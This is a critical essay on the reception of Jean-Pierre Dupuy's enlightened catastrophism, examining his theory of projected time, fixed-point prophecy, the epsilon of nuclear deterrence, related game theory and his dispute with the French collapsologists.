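# Criticisms and reception of Jean-Pierre Dupuy's enlightened catastrophism

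## What Dupuy proposed and why

Enlightened catastrophism, also translated as "enlightened doomsaying", is a doctrine about disasters that people could still prevent, such as severe climate change or nuclear war. The French philosopher Jean-Pierre Dupuy proposed it in his 2002 book *Pour un catastrophisme éclairé*. He argued that people fail to avert such disasters because they do not believe in them, even when they know the facts. He therefore proposed that people regard the catastrophe as a real and fixed part of the future, so that it moves them to avert it.

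Dupuy, born in 1941, taught social and political philosophy at the École Polytechnique in Paris and has taught for decades at Stanford. On his Stanford page, he describes himself as a philosopher with a background in mathematics and logic, and the theory draws on both. He wrote the 2002 book in the aftermath of the September 11 attacks, and Michigan State University Press published the English translation, *How to Think About Catastrophe*, in November 2022. He extended his thinking about the future to markets in *Economy and the Future* (2014) and to nuclear deterrence in *The War That Must Not Occur* (2023).

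### Knowing without believing

Dupuy thinks the obstacle to action is disbelief, not the scientific uncertainty commonly blamed for governments' delay. "We do not believe what we know", he wrote in *Rational Choice before the Apocalypse*, a paper he gave at Stanford in April 2005. This diagnosis is the starting point for his criticism of the precautionary principle, the rule that scientific uncertainty should not delay proportionate measures against grave damage.

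Climate change is Dupuy's main case. In *Enlightened Doomsaying and the Concern for the Future*, he points out that scientists had been warning of global warming for more than a quarter of a century with little effect. Their forecasts for the end of this century ranged from about two to six degrees Celsius of warming, but he says half of that spread came from not knowing what people would do about their emissions. He argues that it would therefore be absurd to blame people's inaction on uncertainty about whether they will act.

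Part of Dupuy's explanation for this disbelief is psychological. He cites an English researcher who found that communities tend to recognise a risk only as far as they think solutions exist. People do not take a danger seriously if doing so would mean giving up what they have learned to call progress. Dupuy also recalls Primo Levi, the Italian writer who survived Auschwitz. Levi asked why many European Jews refused to believe in the extermination even on the railway platform at the camp, and answered with an old German adage: things that are not morally possible cannot exist.

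The other part of the answer concerns time, and it draws on the French philosopher Henri Bergson. On 4 August 1914 Bergson learned that Germany had declared war on France. Until that day, he recalled, the war had seemed to him "at one and the same time as probable and as impossible". When it came, he was struck by how easily it had become real. Dupuy sees the same pattern in the reaction to September 11, when people said that the worst had now *become* possible, as if it had not been possible the day before. On this view a catastrophe creates its own possibility by happening, but anyone who wants to prevent it has to believe in it before it happens. If prevention works, people think the disaster could never have happened, and the effort looks wasted.

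This evidence is suggestive but rather thin. Bergson published his recollection in 1932, eighteen years after the event, and one man's memory of a mood cannot establish why states fail to act. Dupuy also offers a rival explanation. In *Principe de précaution et catastrophisme éclairé* (2003), he complains that experts keep quiet in public for fear of causing panic, and that politicians cannot see past five years or the national border. A politician with a five-year horizon may believe a forecast for 2050 and still not act on it.

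Another difficulty is that some of what Dupuy took for disbelief in known facts may have been reasonable doubt about a forecast. In the same article, he lists the coming end of cheap fossil fuel as certain and writes that extraction technology has reached its limits. American companies then more than doubled their country's oil output between 2008 and 2019, largely by fracturing shale. His point about warming has held up much better.

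### The prophet who wants to be wrong

If disbelief is the obstacle, someone has to make the catastrophe believable, but nobody thanks the person who predicted a disaster when it comes. If it doesn't come, people laugh at the false alarm and rarely consider that the warning may have prevented the disaster.

Hans Jonas, the German philosopher whose *The Imperative of Responsibility* is the starting point for much of Dupuy's ethics, defended the prophet on this ground. "The prophecy of doom is made to avert its coming", Jonas wrote. He thought it the height of injustice to mock alarmists afterwards because things had not turned out so badly, since having been wrong may be their merit. *Technology Philosophy and Faith*, a discussion of Jonas in the Claremont Review of Books, explains the underlying assumption that such a prediction has a practical purpose rather than a theoretical one, so its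 worth does not depend on whether it comes true.

Dupuy wants something stronger, and he finds it in a story by Günther Anders, a friend and fellow student of Jonas who wrote about the atomic bomb. Anders retold the biblical flood several times. In the version Dupuy quotes, Noah is tired of announcing a flood that never arrives. He puts on sackcloth and covers his head with ashes, which only a man mourning a beloved child or his wife may do, and goes into the city. A crowd gathers and asks who has died. Noah answers that many people have, and that they themselves are the dead. When they ask when it happened, he says tomorrow. The day after tomorrow, the flood will be something that has been, and nobody will be left to mourn, so he is mourning tomorrow's dead today. He then goes home and washes off the ashes. That evening a carpenter knocks at his door and says, "Let me help you build an ark,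 so that it may become false."

Jonas's prophet warns of what will happen unless people act. Anders's Noah speaks of the flood in the future perfect, as already over, and this reaches the carpenter after years of ordinary warnings had failed. Dupuy takes the parable as a model for making a catastrophe credible. But the carpenter can falsify only the deaths, because an ark saves people from drowning even though the flood itself may remain fixed. The parable is less helpful for nuclear war or a ruined climate, where Dupuy wants people to avert the event itself.

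### Two pictures of time

Dupuy contrasts two conceptions of time to turn Noah's way of speaking into a theory. *Perfect Prediction Equilibrium* (Fourny, Reiche and Dupuy, 2014) records that he had named both by 2000.

Dupuy calls the ordinary conception of time *occurring time* (in French, *temps de l'histoire*). It has the shape of a decision tree. Imagine a town below a weak dam. From the present, one branch leads to a burst dam and another to a dry town, and both are possible. An engineer announces that the dam will burst, the town pays for repairs, and the dam holds. The flood did not happen, but it will always be true that it could have. There is no paradox, because the engineer was describing what would happen without the repairs, not really predicting the future.

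For Dupuy that is also the weakness of occurring time. The flood she spoke of existed only in a possible world, and people find it hard to fear something they regard as unreal. In the introduction to *The War That Must Not Occur*, he writes that if a catastrophe is merely possible, its non-occurrence is equally possible, and people will lack sufficient motive to delay it. This does not follow logically, because two outcomes can both be possible while one is far more likely. A ninety per cent chance that a dam will burst is an excellent reason to repair it. The claim can therefore hold only as a psychological one, which makes it depend on the diagnosis of disbelief.

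The alternative is *projected time* (*temps du projet*), and its shape is a loop:

1. People take the future to be as fixed as the past. Whatever is not part of the present or the future is impossible, so there are no unrealised possibilities.
2. They anticipate that future and react to it.
3. Their reactions cause what happens next.
4. What happens next has to be the very future that they anticipated.

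Causation still runs forwards in this picture, but anticipation runs from future to past. Fourny and his co-authors describe this link by distinguishing causal from counterfactual dependence. One thing depends counterfactually on another if it would have been different had the other been different, and this can be true even when neither causes the other.

One of their examples is a game of trust. Peter can walk away, which leaves him and Mary with 0 each, or he can trust her. If he trusts her, she can keep her side of the bargain, which gives them 1 each, or cheat, which gives her 2 and him −1. In occurring time, Mary treats Peter's trust as fixed once he has given it, so she cheats. Peter foresees this and walks away, so both get 0. In projected time, Mary reasons that if she cheated, Peter would have foreseen it and would never have trusted her. So she keeps the bargain, Peter foresees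 that too, and each gets 1. Because Peter is good at predicting her, Mary reasons as if his earlier move depended on her later one, though she does not change the past.

Dupuy also thinks that projected time is closer to common sense than it sounds. After a momentous event, people often feel that it was bound to happen, even though they did not think so beforehand. On his account, the event creates its own necessity in retrospect. His favourite illustration, in *Penser les événements extrêmes* (2010), comes from the French presidential election of 1995. In January of that year, the leading polling institute declared that if Édouard Balladur won in May, one would be able to say that the election had been decided before it took place. Jacques Chirac won, so the condition was never met. The example illustrates the feeling well but does not show that time works this way, since a person who thinks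 "it had to happen" may simply be showing hindsight bias.

Dupuy accepts the awkward consequence that prevention makes no sense in projected time. To prevent something is to turn it into a possibility that never comes about, and projected time contains no such possibilities. People in the town below the dam cannot say that they avoided a flood that might have come.

### The fixed point and the French Plan

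To predict the future in projected time, a forecaster must allow for the effect of the prediction and look for a *fixed point*, a predicted future that still comes true after people have heard the prediction and reacted to it. If *f*(*x*) is what happens once people have been told to expect *x*, a fixed point is a value for which *f*(*x*) = *x*.

Suppose that 90,000 cars will take a certain motorway on Saturday if nobody issues a forecast, and that for every two cars in the forecast, one driver stays at home. A forecast of *x* cars then results in *f*(*x*) = 90,000 − *x*/2 cars on the road. If the forecast is 90,000, only 45,000 cars turn up, so issuing the forecast makes it false. If it is 60,000, 30,000 drivers stay at home and the forecast is correct. The first figure works as a warning in occurring time, while the second is a prediction in projected time. This may explain why Dupuy can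 use traffic forecasts both ways in the 2010 article. He treats Bison Futé, the French traffic service, as an example of prevention, because its unstated aim is to keep drivers off the road. A few paragraphs later, he lists the next day's traffic among the futures that modern "prophets" announce as if they were written in the stars, though everyone knows that the drivers make the traffic.

His best example is the French national Plan, an economic programme that officials drew up every few years after the Second World War, in consultation with employers and unions. Pierre Massé ran the planning office from 1959 to 1966. Dupuy draws on the economist Roger Guesnerie, who described the planners as wanting a picture of the future "sufficiently optimistic to be desirable" and believable enough that people would act to make it real.

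A steelmaker builds a new mill only if it expects carmakers to expand, and carmakers expand only if they expect to find the steel. If both believe the Plan's figures, both invest without being forced to, and the figures come true. The image is a fixed point because people *want* it and, once they find it credible, they react in ways that move events towards it.

However, Guesnerie's formula describes an ambition, and Dupuy offers no evidence that the Plan's forecasts caused the growth they predicted. West Germany also grew fast in those years without a national plan. Massé himself was more modest in *Le Plan ou l'Anti-hasard*, where he presented the Plan as a way to bring together and harmonise initiatives that sometimes conflict, and wrote that it could not abolish chance. The example does establish that people can coordinate on a shared picture of the future without contradiction, provided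 they like that picture.

### The same loop with a future nobody wants

Enlightened catastrophism asks people to coordinate in the same way on a future they dread. Dupuy tries rewriting Guesnerie's formula so that the aim would be an image of the future "sufficiently catastrophic to be repulsive" and credible enough to prompt the actions that would prevent that future.

Belief in the Plan's image of the future pushed events towards that image, but belief in a coming catastrophe pushes events away from it. If people expect the catastrophe, they act to prevent it and it does not happen, so the catastrophe is not a fixed point. If the forecaster instead announces that all will be well, and Dupuy's diagnosis is right, people relax and the catastrophe comes, so safety is not a fixed point either. Because a nuclear war either takes place or does not, the forecaster cannot settle on an intermediate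 value, as the traffic forecaster could.

Dupuy compares the doomsayer to a judge in literature who kills people because it is written that they will commit a crime, so they never commit it. Versions of this judge appear in Voltaire's *Zadig* and Philip K. Dick's story "The Minority Report". Dupuy uses a line from Steven Spielberg's film of the story to state the objection that it's not the future if you stop it. He calls this family of puzzles the Jonas paradox, after both Hans Jonas and the biblical Jonah, whose name in French is also Jonas. Jonah ran away when God sent him to announce the destruction of Nineveh.

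*Making Catastrophe 'Possible'*, Childs's review of the English translation of the 2002 book, quotes both halves of the paradox. Dupuy holds that catastrophes are "ineluctable" and, two pages later, that people must predict them "so that they will not come true". The second claim would be no problem in occurring time, where a warning does not have to come true. But Dupuy gave up occurring time because its warnings failed to move anyone, and in projected time a future that does not come true was never the future at all. If people avert the catastrophe, it was never fixed, and it is hard to say what they were coordinating on. Dupuy first grants this objection in full, writing that "The paradox is unresolved", and then offers a solution that relies on an indeterminacy in the future itself.

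## Is projected time coherent?

In the 2005 Stanford paper, Dupuy concedes that the catastrophe cannot be the fixed point, so his solution leaves a flaw in the loop. In his version of Guesnerie's formula, the image of the future should lead people to prevent that future, but he adds the proviso "barring an accident".

### An accident written into the future

Dupuy calls the probability of this accident ε (epsilon, the usual symbol for a very small quantity). He claims that deterrence works with probability 1 − ε *because* it fails with probability ε. In occurring time that would be a tautology, since whatever fails one time in a thousand works the other 999 times. In projected time it is a substantive claim, because it does not hold when ε = 0. If the future contains no catastrophe, the catastrophe is impossible, so nobody fears it. Deterrence therefore gets closer to perfect as ε shrinks,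 but fails when ε reaches zero.

A comparison with criminal law makes the idea less odd. In *On the Rationality and Ethics of Nuclear Deterrence*, Dupuy (2021) points out that punishment deters only if some people break the law and others see them punished. Nuclear deterrence cannot rely on such examples, because even one failure would be too many. The accident in the future has to serve as the example instead.

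Dupuy insists that ε does not measure ignorance. He opens the 2005 paper with Werner Heisenberg's principle in quantum physics, whose German name can mean either uncertainty, which concerns our knowledge, or indeterminacy, which concerns things as they are, and he intends the second meaning. He holds that the future itself contains both the catastrophe and its absence in a "superposition", the physicists' term for a state that combines outcomes that seem mutually exclusive. He also denies that the two outcomes are branches of a fork, and says that the accident is already there in the future, "rather like a slip of the pen".

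Dupuy has separate arguments that some uncertainty is objective. For example, nobody can predict when a financial bubble will burst, because it would burst at once if people believed the prediction. But a future that nobody can foresee may still have a single definite outcome, and Dupuy needs a future that holds two incompatible ones.

### What ε could measure

An example that Dupuy does not use shows the difficulty. Suppose ε were an ordinary probability and the risk of nuclear war were 1 per cent every year, regardless of what had happened before. The chance of a century without war would be 0.99^100, or about 37 per cent. If governments cut the yearly risk to 0.1 per cent, the chance would rise to about 90 per cent. Every cut would help and zero would be best, whereas Dupuy holds that zero is the one value of ε at which deterrence fails.

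Dupuy has to reject this calculation because it treats every year as a fork between war and peace. Yet in 2005 he called ε a probability and compared it to those of quantum mechanics. In *Les paradoxes de la prophétie de malheur* (2020), he writes that nobody can assign probabilities to this kind of uncertainty, because probabilities presuppose disjunctions (war or no war) and a necessary future has only conjunctions (war and no war). He also declines to pursue the quantum analogy because he thinks doing so would raise too many problems.

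It is hard to say what ε means after that. Physicists check quantum probabilities by repeating an experiment and counting the results, but Dupuy regards each catastrophe as a singular event, so ε cannot be checked this way. He has also ruled out treating it as a degree of belief, since that would measure our knowledge. That leaves the 2020 description of ε as a "weight" that should be as small as possible, and infinitesimal in the case of a world nuclear war. Even this is awkward, because there is no smallest positive number. Half of any ε would always be better, yet Dupuy's scheme fails if ε is zero.

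The word "conjunction" is a more serious problem because, taken literally, it means war and no war on the same day, which is a contradiction. A quantum superposition avoids contradiction because neither outcome is definite until someone measures it. But Dupuy wanted people to fear the war as real and fixed, which it can't be if it is not definite.

In 2005 Dupuy described improbability as an element of reality, but in 2020 he writes of the weight that people grant to the catastrophe in the future they announce. The later wording allows a more modest reading, in which ε measures nothing in the world and expresses a rule that doomsayers must always give the catastrophe some weight, however small. This rule is coherent, but it no longer needs a theory of time.

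### What the game theory supports

The loop itself has firmer support. In a 2000 paper on what he called projected equilibrium, Dupuy conjectured that players who predict each other perfectly would always reach exactly one outcome. He also thought this outcome would be Pareto-optimal, meaning that no other outcome would be better for one player without being worse for another. Fourny and colleagues later proved all of this for finite games in which players take turns, see every earlier move and are never indifferent between two outcomes.

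Fourny and his co-authors start from Newcomb's problem. A transparent box contains $1,000. An opaque box contains $1 million if a very reliable predictor foresaw that you would take only that box, and nothing if the predictor foresaw that you would take both. Some people take both, because the contents are already fixed and taking both always yields $1,000 more than taking only the opaque box. Others take only the opaque box, reasoning that if they had chosen differently, the predictor would have foreseen that too. Fourny and his co-authors consider both choices rational, depending on whether one assumes that the prediction depends counterfactually on the choice, and they acknowledge that philosophers have reached no consensus. Projected time is built on the assumption that the prediction does depend on the choice, as those who take only the opaque box believe.

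The proof works by elimination. If a player who foresaw an outcome could guarantee a better result by leaving the path to it, foreseeing that outcome would prevent it, so the players rule it out as impossible. They repeat this with the remaining outcomes until one is left.

This method predicts that deterrence fails in a simple game of nuclear conflict, which is not one of the paper's three worked examples. Suppose that country A can keep the peace, which leaves both countries with 0, or attack country B. If A attacks, B can give in, which gives A 1 and B −1, or retaliate, which gives both −10. If A foresaw retaliation, it would keep the peace, and B would have no attack to retaliate against. The players therefore rule out retaliation. That leaves A to choose between peace at 0 and victory at 1, so A attacks and B gives in.

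The threat has dropped out of the reasoning because it would have worked, which is the failure Dupuy identified at ε = 0. This is evidence that he found a real problem. It does not show that ε solves the problem, because the theorem covers only games without chance moves and so cannot account for an accident. Dupuy added an appendix to *The War That Must Not Occur* that recasts his argument about deterrence as a radical reconstruction of game theory.

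The guarantee of a single outcome also doesn't hold for every game. Fourny extended the idea to games in which players choose without seeing each other's moves. As he recalls in *Perfect Prediction in Minkowski Spacetime* (2019), such games have at most one equilibrium of this kind, and some have none. So in some situations, no prediction would come true once people reacted to it, and a doomsayer could well be in one of them.

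Projected time also creates a problem for Mary's reasoning in the trust game. She keeps her bargain because, if she cheated, Peter would have foreseen it. But in projected time whatever never happens is impossible, including her cheating, and on the standard theories of counterfactuals any "if" statement whose condition is impossible is trivially true. It would be just as true that if Mary cheated, Peter would have trusted her anyway, so her reasoning would no longer give her grounds to keep the bargain. *Kripke Semantics of the Perfectly Transparent Equilibrium* (2018), which presents Fourny's formal logic for these games, credits Dupuy with the underlying idea but relies on possible worlds to state the counterfactuals.

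Dupuy also relies on possible worlds. His essay *MAD Made World*, which the editors of the journal *Inference* translated and adapted from French, draws on the American philosopher Alvin Plantinga. Plantinga argued that a free agent has counterfactual power over the past, meaning that she can do something such that, if she did it, the past would have been different. The essay then sets the condition that the future must not be causally prevented by the past it counterfactually determines. This defines the loop clearly and consistently, but Plantinga's agent has an alternative that she does not take.

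Dupuy tries to solve this problem by holding that a catastrophe's absence is possible until the catastrophe happens, but that once it has happened, its absence was always impossible. This lets Mary reason with "if" again while she is deliberating, but it has the drawback of making truths about what is possible depend on the date.

### Jonah and the forty-first day

Shores (2022), in *Diabolical Diagramming*, gives the most careful reconstruction of how these dated truths are supposed to work, drawing on several of Dupuy's books and lectures and on the story of Jonah. Jonah first runs away from his mission, then tells Nineveh that it will fall in forty days. The people repent, and God spares the city. According to Dupuy, Jonah fled because he foresaw this ending, which would make him a false prophet. Projected time is supposed to let a prophecy like his be true and still save the city.

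Shores begins with a simpler version of the theory. People regard the catastrophe as certain to come but leave its date open, and their efforts keep pushing it back. This is consistent, and it fits a remark of Dupuy's that fate may forget about us for a very long time, "but not forever". But it makes the catastrophe the fixed point, which Dupuy has ruled out, so Shores reconstructs a second version with three moments:

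- t1 is the day on which the prophet speaks.
- t2 is some unspecified later moment at which the catastrophe strikes.
- t3 is a fixed date after that.

Speaking at t1, the prophet says that by t3 the catastrophe will necessarily have taken place, rather than directly predicting the event at t2. In Jonah's case, t1 is the day he preaches and t3 can be the forty-first day. His statement is true when he makes it, but if Nineveh is still standing on the forty-first day, it is false from then on. Shores concludes that Dupuy has made the model logically consistent by attaching truth values to dates.

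He is right that the contradiction has gone. "The shop is open" can be true at noon and false at midnight without paradox. But that sentence changes its truth value because the shop closes, whereas Jonah's statement is about the same forty-first day whenever anyone makes it. Something has to make it true on the first day, and the fall of Nineveh cannot, because Nineveh never falls. The obvious candidate is the state of the city when Jonah speaks, wicked and heading for destruction. Then his prophecy describes where things are heading unless people change, which is what a warning does in occurring time.

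Dupuy has a general answer to such objections. In a 2013 lecture at Stanford that Shores cites, he required a metaphysics to be consistent and then "not true, but useful" for the problem at hand. He appealed to the mathematician Henri Poincaré, who held that we choose one geometry over another because it is more convenient, not because it is truer. The comparison is fair, because occurring time and projected time agree about everything that actually happens and differ only about what could have happened, so we cannot choose between them by observation.

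But although usefulness excuses a theory from being true, Dupuy's own first criterion still requires it to be consistent. The appeal to usefulness is also hard to reconcile with the larger ambition of the 2002 book. François-David Sebbah, an early French reviewer, read the book as a metaphysical foundation for Jonas's ethics, and Dupuy encourages that reading when he endorses Jonas's conviction that there is no ethics without metaphysics. It is strange to offer such a foundation without claiming that it is true. Dupuy objected to occurring time because it makes the future catastrophe unreal, and treating projected time as a convenient fiction does not solve that problem.

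### Causing a future that would have come anyway

Shores says he is not trying to find fault, but in an endnote he raises good doubts about the structure of projected time. He asks how the future can depend causally on the present without depending on it counterfactually, since doing something different today would seem to cause a different future.

An earlier fact can certainly depend counterfactually on a later one without being caused by it. Shores was writing in Ankara. If he had been in New York at that moment, he could not have been in Ankara a second earlier, but his location at one moment does not cause his location the moment before.

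Dupuy illustrates the future with Oedipus, who kills his father and marries his mother whichever road he takes. His actions fulfil the prophecy, but other actions would have fulfilled it too. Philosophers of causation discuss more ordinary cases, such as an assassin who shoots a president while a second assassin stands ready to fire if the first one misses. The first shot causes the death, although the president would have died without it.

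So the combination is possible, but each case needs a backup cause that would bring about the same outcome anyway. For the president's death it is the second assassin, and for Oedipus it is the gods. The climate has no such backup. If people burn half as much coal, no other mechanism restores the warming they have avoided.

Dupuy's 2020 article gives a better answer. When a group sets its own future, as the French planners did, its members treat that future as fixed while knowing that it depends causally on what they do. He calls this a convention, which people accept because they have given it to themselves. For example, a family that has set a wedding date books the hall as if the date were beyond its control, though it could still move the wedding. This answers Shores by treating the future's independence from people's actions as a rule of deliberation, but it gives up the stronger claim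 that the future would be the same whatever people did.

### Repeated escapes and near misses

Shores also asks what happens when t3 arrives without a catastrophe. Perhaps people start a new loop with a later date. Suppose that in 1990 they declare that a nuclear war will have happened by 2000, and that they make the same declaration for each of the next two decades. By 2020, a diagram of the three announced futures and the one actual history that departed from each of them would look very much like a tree.

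Dupuy can reply that necessity is only ever retrospective. Once 2000 has passed peacefully, it becomes true that there was never going to be a war by then, so the abandoned branch never existed. This reply removes the branches from the theory, but people still remember them. Anyone who has lived through three such dates will treat the fourth announcement as one more forecast that may fail, which is how people treat forecasts in occurring time.

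The world came very close to nuclear war several dozen times during and after the Cold War. Robert McNamara, the American defence secretary under Kennedy and Johnson, concluded that deterrence had not worked and that "we lucked out". In his 2020 model of the nuclear near miss, Dupuy suggests that the close calls may themselves have protected people by keeping them from growing complacent. The fixed point is then an apocalypse that very nearly happened but did not.

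Dupuy explains the feeling with a story about his daughter, who took an Air France flight from Rio de Janeiro to Paris the day before the same flight disappeared at sea. He was still shaken years later, and he doubts that he would have felt the same fear if she had flown a week, a month or a year earlier. Planes land safely every day, but after a near miss people keep picturing the catastrophe that did not happen.

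The near-miss model is convincing as psychology, and it gives ε a content that the talk of superposition lacked. People remember how close they came, and the memory keeps them careful. But a miss is near only because things could easily have gone the other way. Dupuy is shaken because his daughter could have been on the next day's plane, and projected time excludes unrealised possibilities of that kind. He also quotes Bernard Brodie, an early American nuclear strategist, who thought that deterrence works well partly because people fear that it *may* fail in some great crisis. Occurring time is enough to account for that fear. By explaining how an avoided catastrophe can go on frightening people, the near-miss model weakens the case for abandoning the ordinary picture of time.

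### Why not fix a good future?

Finally, Shores asks why anyone would need to prophesy doom if people really believed in projected time. They could take a future without the catastrophe as their fixed point, and would then be able to do only the things that lead to that future.

Dupuy falls back on the argument that people relax when they are reassured. He quotes the German philosopher Karl Jaspers, who wrote that anyone who is certain of peace behaves carelessly and unintentionally leads us into war.

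This objection works against a bare announcement that all will be well, but not against one that includes the effort required. The French planners promised steel mills along with the steel. A government could likewise announce a stable climate in 2060 together with the closed coal plants and rebuilt power grids that produce it. People who took that whole future as fixed would have no reason to relax, because they would expect their own work to be part of it.

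Dupuy himself comes close to this in his other model from 2020, which he takes from the title of Philip K. Dick's story "The Minority Report". In the story, three seers predict each crime, and the majority prevails when they disagree. The dissenting vision then accompanies the verdict, as a minority opinion accompanies a United States Supreme Court ruling and is part of it despite contradicting it. Dupuy writes that a prophecy of doom should have the same form. It should announce happiness, which consists in avoiding the misfortune, and the misfortune should appear only as a watermark.

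A court's judgment can contain two opinions because a text can record a disagreement, but a day in 2060 cannot contain both a nuclear war and its absence. The minority report therefore shows how to word a prophecy but leaves open how a single future could contain both outcomes. It also reverses the order of the original proposal. In 2002 Dupuy asked people to regard the catastrophe as fixed, but here the majority verdict, which they are to take as their future, is that they escape.

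## The charge of fatalism and the dispute with the collapsologists

Even a consistent theory of a fixed future might leave people with no reason to act. The charge of fatalism against Dupuy can be set out in three steps:

1. If the catastrophe is a fixed part of the future, nothing we do matters.
2. If nothing we do matters, we have no reason to act.
3. So anyone who regards the catastrophe as fixed, as Dupuy asks, has no reason to act.

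Ancient philosophers called this pattern the idle argument. In Cicero's version, a sick man reasons that if he is fated to recover, he will recover whether or not he calls a doctor, so there is no point in calling one. The Stoic Chrysippus answered that the man may be fated both to call the doctor and to recover through the doctor's treatment.

Dupuy likewise denies the first premise. In projected time, people's reactions cause the future, so what they do matters even though the outcome is fixed. This is a good answer when people want that future. French planners who took growth as fixed still had to build the steel mills, because the mills would bring about the growth.

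This answer is much worse when the future is a catastrophe, because people's actions then matter only as causes of the disaster. Gillouard (2020) states the difficulty clearly in *L'éthique en temps de catastrophe*, a comparison of catastrophist thinkers. In projected time, present actions cause the future, but the future would have been the same if people had acted otherwise. The first premise is therefore false if "matters" means "causes something" and true if it means "makes a difference", which is what people who want to avert a disaster need their actions to do.

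Gillouard finds one way out in the 2002 book, in the version of the theory that leaves the date of the catastrophe open, so that vigilant people can keep postponing it. That would give them a reason to act, just as people who know they will die still have good reason to see a doctor. But Gillouard objects that an unlimited delay brings back two possible futures, one in which the catastrophe strikes and one in which it is postponed forever. People then have a reason to act because the future is open, as it is in occurring time.

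### How the collapsologists took up the idea

In 2015 Pablo Servigne and Raphaël Stevens coined the term "collapsology" in *Comment tout peut s'effondrer* ("How everything can collapse"). They defined collapse as a process after which services regulated by law no longer provide most people with water, food, housing or energy at a reasonable cost. The book became a bestseller, and by late 2018 posters for its sequel hung in the Paris metro. Cassely and Fourquet (2020), in *La France : patrie de la collapsologie ?*, compared opinion in five Western countries and found that the idea was most widely accepted in France and Italy.

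Dupuy influenced the collapsologists. The philosopher Catherine Larrère, who wrote a book against them with the agronomist and sociologist Raphaël Larrère, told André (2020) that they claim to be continuing his work, but she thinks they changed it. Dupuy puts the catastrophe into our picture of the future so that we avoid it, whereas the collapsologists consider it inevitable and ask people to adapt. His ideas also reached popular culture, if loosely. Portelli, in *Images et temporalités de l'effondrement*, finds an echo of projected time in the looped story of the 2019 television series *L'Effondrement*, but adds that the series does not keep the concept's meaning.

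Servigne and Stevens wrote that collapse "is certain, and that is why it is not tragic", explaining that saying so makes it possible to avoid catastrophic consequences. This sounds like Dupuy's paradox, but it is consistent. It resembles Anders's parable, in which the flood comes and the ark saves people from drowning. A village that is sure the power grid will fail has good reason to dig wells. Servigne and Stevens can therefore answer the charge of fatalism, since people can still reduce the suffering even if the collapse is certain. However, they largely give up on preventing the collapse itself.

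Yves Cochet, a former French environment minister, saw less room for action. In *Devant l'effondrement* (2019), he wrote that humans could now change the fatal trajectory only marginally. He told The New York Review of Books that by 2035 neither the French Republic nor the European Union would exist.

### Dupuy's attack

In April 2020 Dupuy published a critique of collapsology. He thought the collapsologists' cause was just, since nobody can rule out the collapse of industrial civilisation, but he also thought their message was badly confused and could add to panic. They approve of Jonas's prophet, who announces a disaster to avert it. But Dupuy complained that they only announce the disaster, without seeing that they could use their influence on public opinion to avert it.

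Dupuy's main evidence is Cochet's claim that the collapse of globalised society is "certain around 2030", give or take a few years. In the full sentence, which Gillouard quotes, Cochet offers a hypothesis that collapse is possible from 2020, probable in 2025 and certain around 2030. Dupuy replaced the first two stages with an ellipsis, which is not quite fair. Still, "certain" is Cochet's own word, and his remark about the fatal trajectory is just as bleak.

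Dupuy answers this certainty with Jaspers's warning that anyone who is certain of an imminent war helps to bring it about, as does anyone who is certain of peace. Dupuy concludes that the collapsologists and the complacent optimists both make disaster more likely by discouraging action.

He notices that complacency makes the optimists' prediction less likely to come true, while despair makes the collapsologists' prediction more likely to. But if that is so, the collapsologists have found a fixed point, because people who hear that collapse is certain give up, and then it comes. Their prophecy therefore meets the condition that Dupuy sets for a prediction in projected time, and its fault is the future it produces.

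Jaspers is also an awkward ally. He writes that only someone who sees the danger, and never forgets it for a moment, can act rationally to ward it off. Such a person treats war as a serious possibility, which is how people think in occurring time. His mechanism doesn't fully apply to the climate either. A government sure of an attack may strike first, but someone sure that the climate is ruined has no similar motive to burn more coal, and is more likely to stop trying to burn less.

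### Certain and necessary

In a footnote to the same article, Dupuy accuses some collapsologists of confusing what is certain with what is necessary. He also says they wrongly credit him with the maxim that we have the best chance of avoiding the catastrophe if we hold it to be certain. He calls this maxim an absurdity.

The distinction between certainty and necessity is sound. Certainty concerns what people know or believe, while necessity concerns whether things could have been otherwise. Someone looking at a coin can be certain that it shows heads, although it could have landed tails. The millionth digit of pi could not have been different, but most people don't know it. Dupuy can therefore describe a catastrophe as necessary without claiming to be certain that it will happen.

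It is harder to see how this helps him. Anyone who believes that a war is bound to happen also believes that it will happen. To avoid that certainty, Dupuy has to retreat to the conditional claim that if the war comes, it will turn out to have been necessary. This fits his view that necessity is only retrospective, but on that view, if peace lasts, it too will have been necessary. The conditional claim therefore makes war no more believable than peace, so it does not address the disbelief he set out to overcome.

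The collapsologists also had some excuse for the maxim. The subtitle of Dupuy's 2002 book is *Quand l'impossible est certain* ("When the impossible is certain"), and Jonas had argued that, in deciding what to do, we should treat a possible disaster as certain if it threatens humanity's survival.

The maxim is coherent as a psychological claim, which may be true or false. A person who is certain of a disaster cannot consistently think there is a chance of avoiding it, but an observer can say without contradiction that the people most likely to repair a bridge are those who are sure it will fall.

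### An event or a situation

Declerck and Macraigne (2025), in *Collapse, a Simple Question of Time*, argue that Dupuy's dispute with Servigne and Stevens is largely unfounded. They find that the two collapsologists misunderstand Dupuy's thinking when they adopt it, and that he misunderstands theirs when he rejects it. They trace this to each side's assumptions about what a catastrophe or a collapse is. As an alternative, they turn to the French philosopher Gaston Berger, who pioneered the study of the future known in France as *prospective* and distinguished events from situations.

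An event, such as a dam bursting, happens at a particular time, while a situation is a state of affairs that people live in, such as most households having no reliable water supply. Dupuy built his theory around nuclear war, which is an event, but Servigne and Stevens define collapse by the situation in which it ends. If they are certain of that situation but leave open how people will fare in it, they have not closed off the future in the way he alleges.

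This makes Dupuy's disagreement with Servigne and Stevens seem smaller, but it does not resolve his disagreement with Cochet. Cochet gave a date for the collapse and denied that people could do much about it, and both of the gloomy sentences that Dupuy quotes in 2020 come from him. Catherine Larrère also stresses that Cochet and Servigne hold different positions. Cochet expects civil war, while Servigne and his co-authors expect people to help each other. Dupuy was wrong to attribute Cochet's certainty to the whole movement.

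### A catastrophe in slow motion

The contrast between events and situations also matters for Dupuy's own theory. Gillouard argues that the theory suits sudden disasters set off by an accident or an error, such as a nuclear war, but not gradual ones. Global warming, for example, is caused by countless ordinary activities, so there is no single error to postpone.

In *« Ce ne sera pas un bang, mais un long gémissement »*, Dupuy (2022) writes that we should perhaps fear a long worsening of our present troubles more than one great catastrophe. The title adapts T. S. Eliot's line about the world ending with a whimper instead of a bang. Dupuy thinks people will most likely adapt to climate change instead of stopping it, and he finds this the least cheering prospect because human beings can adjust to terrible conditions.

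His example is Easter Island. In the familiar account, popularised by Jared Diamond in *Collapse*, the islanders destroyed their own society by cutting down their trees. The archaeologists Terry Hunt and Carl Lipo instead blame the deforestation on rats that arrived in the settlers' canoes, and they regard what followed as a success. The trees and birds disappeared, and without wood for canoes the islanders could no longer fish in the open sea, but they survived, partly by eating the rats. Dupuy asks whether we want to live like that.

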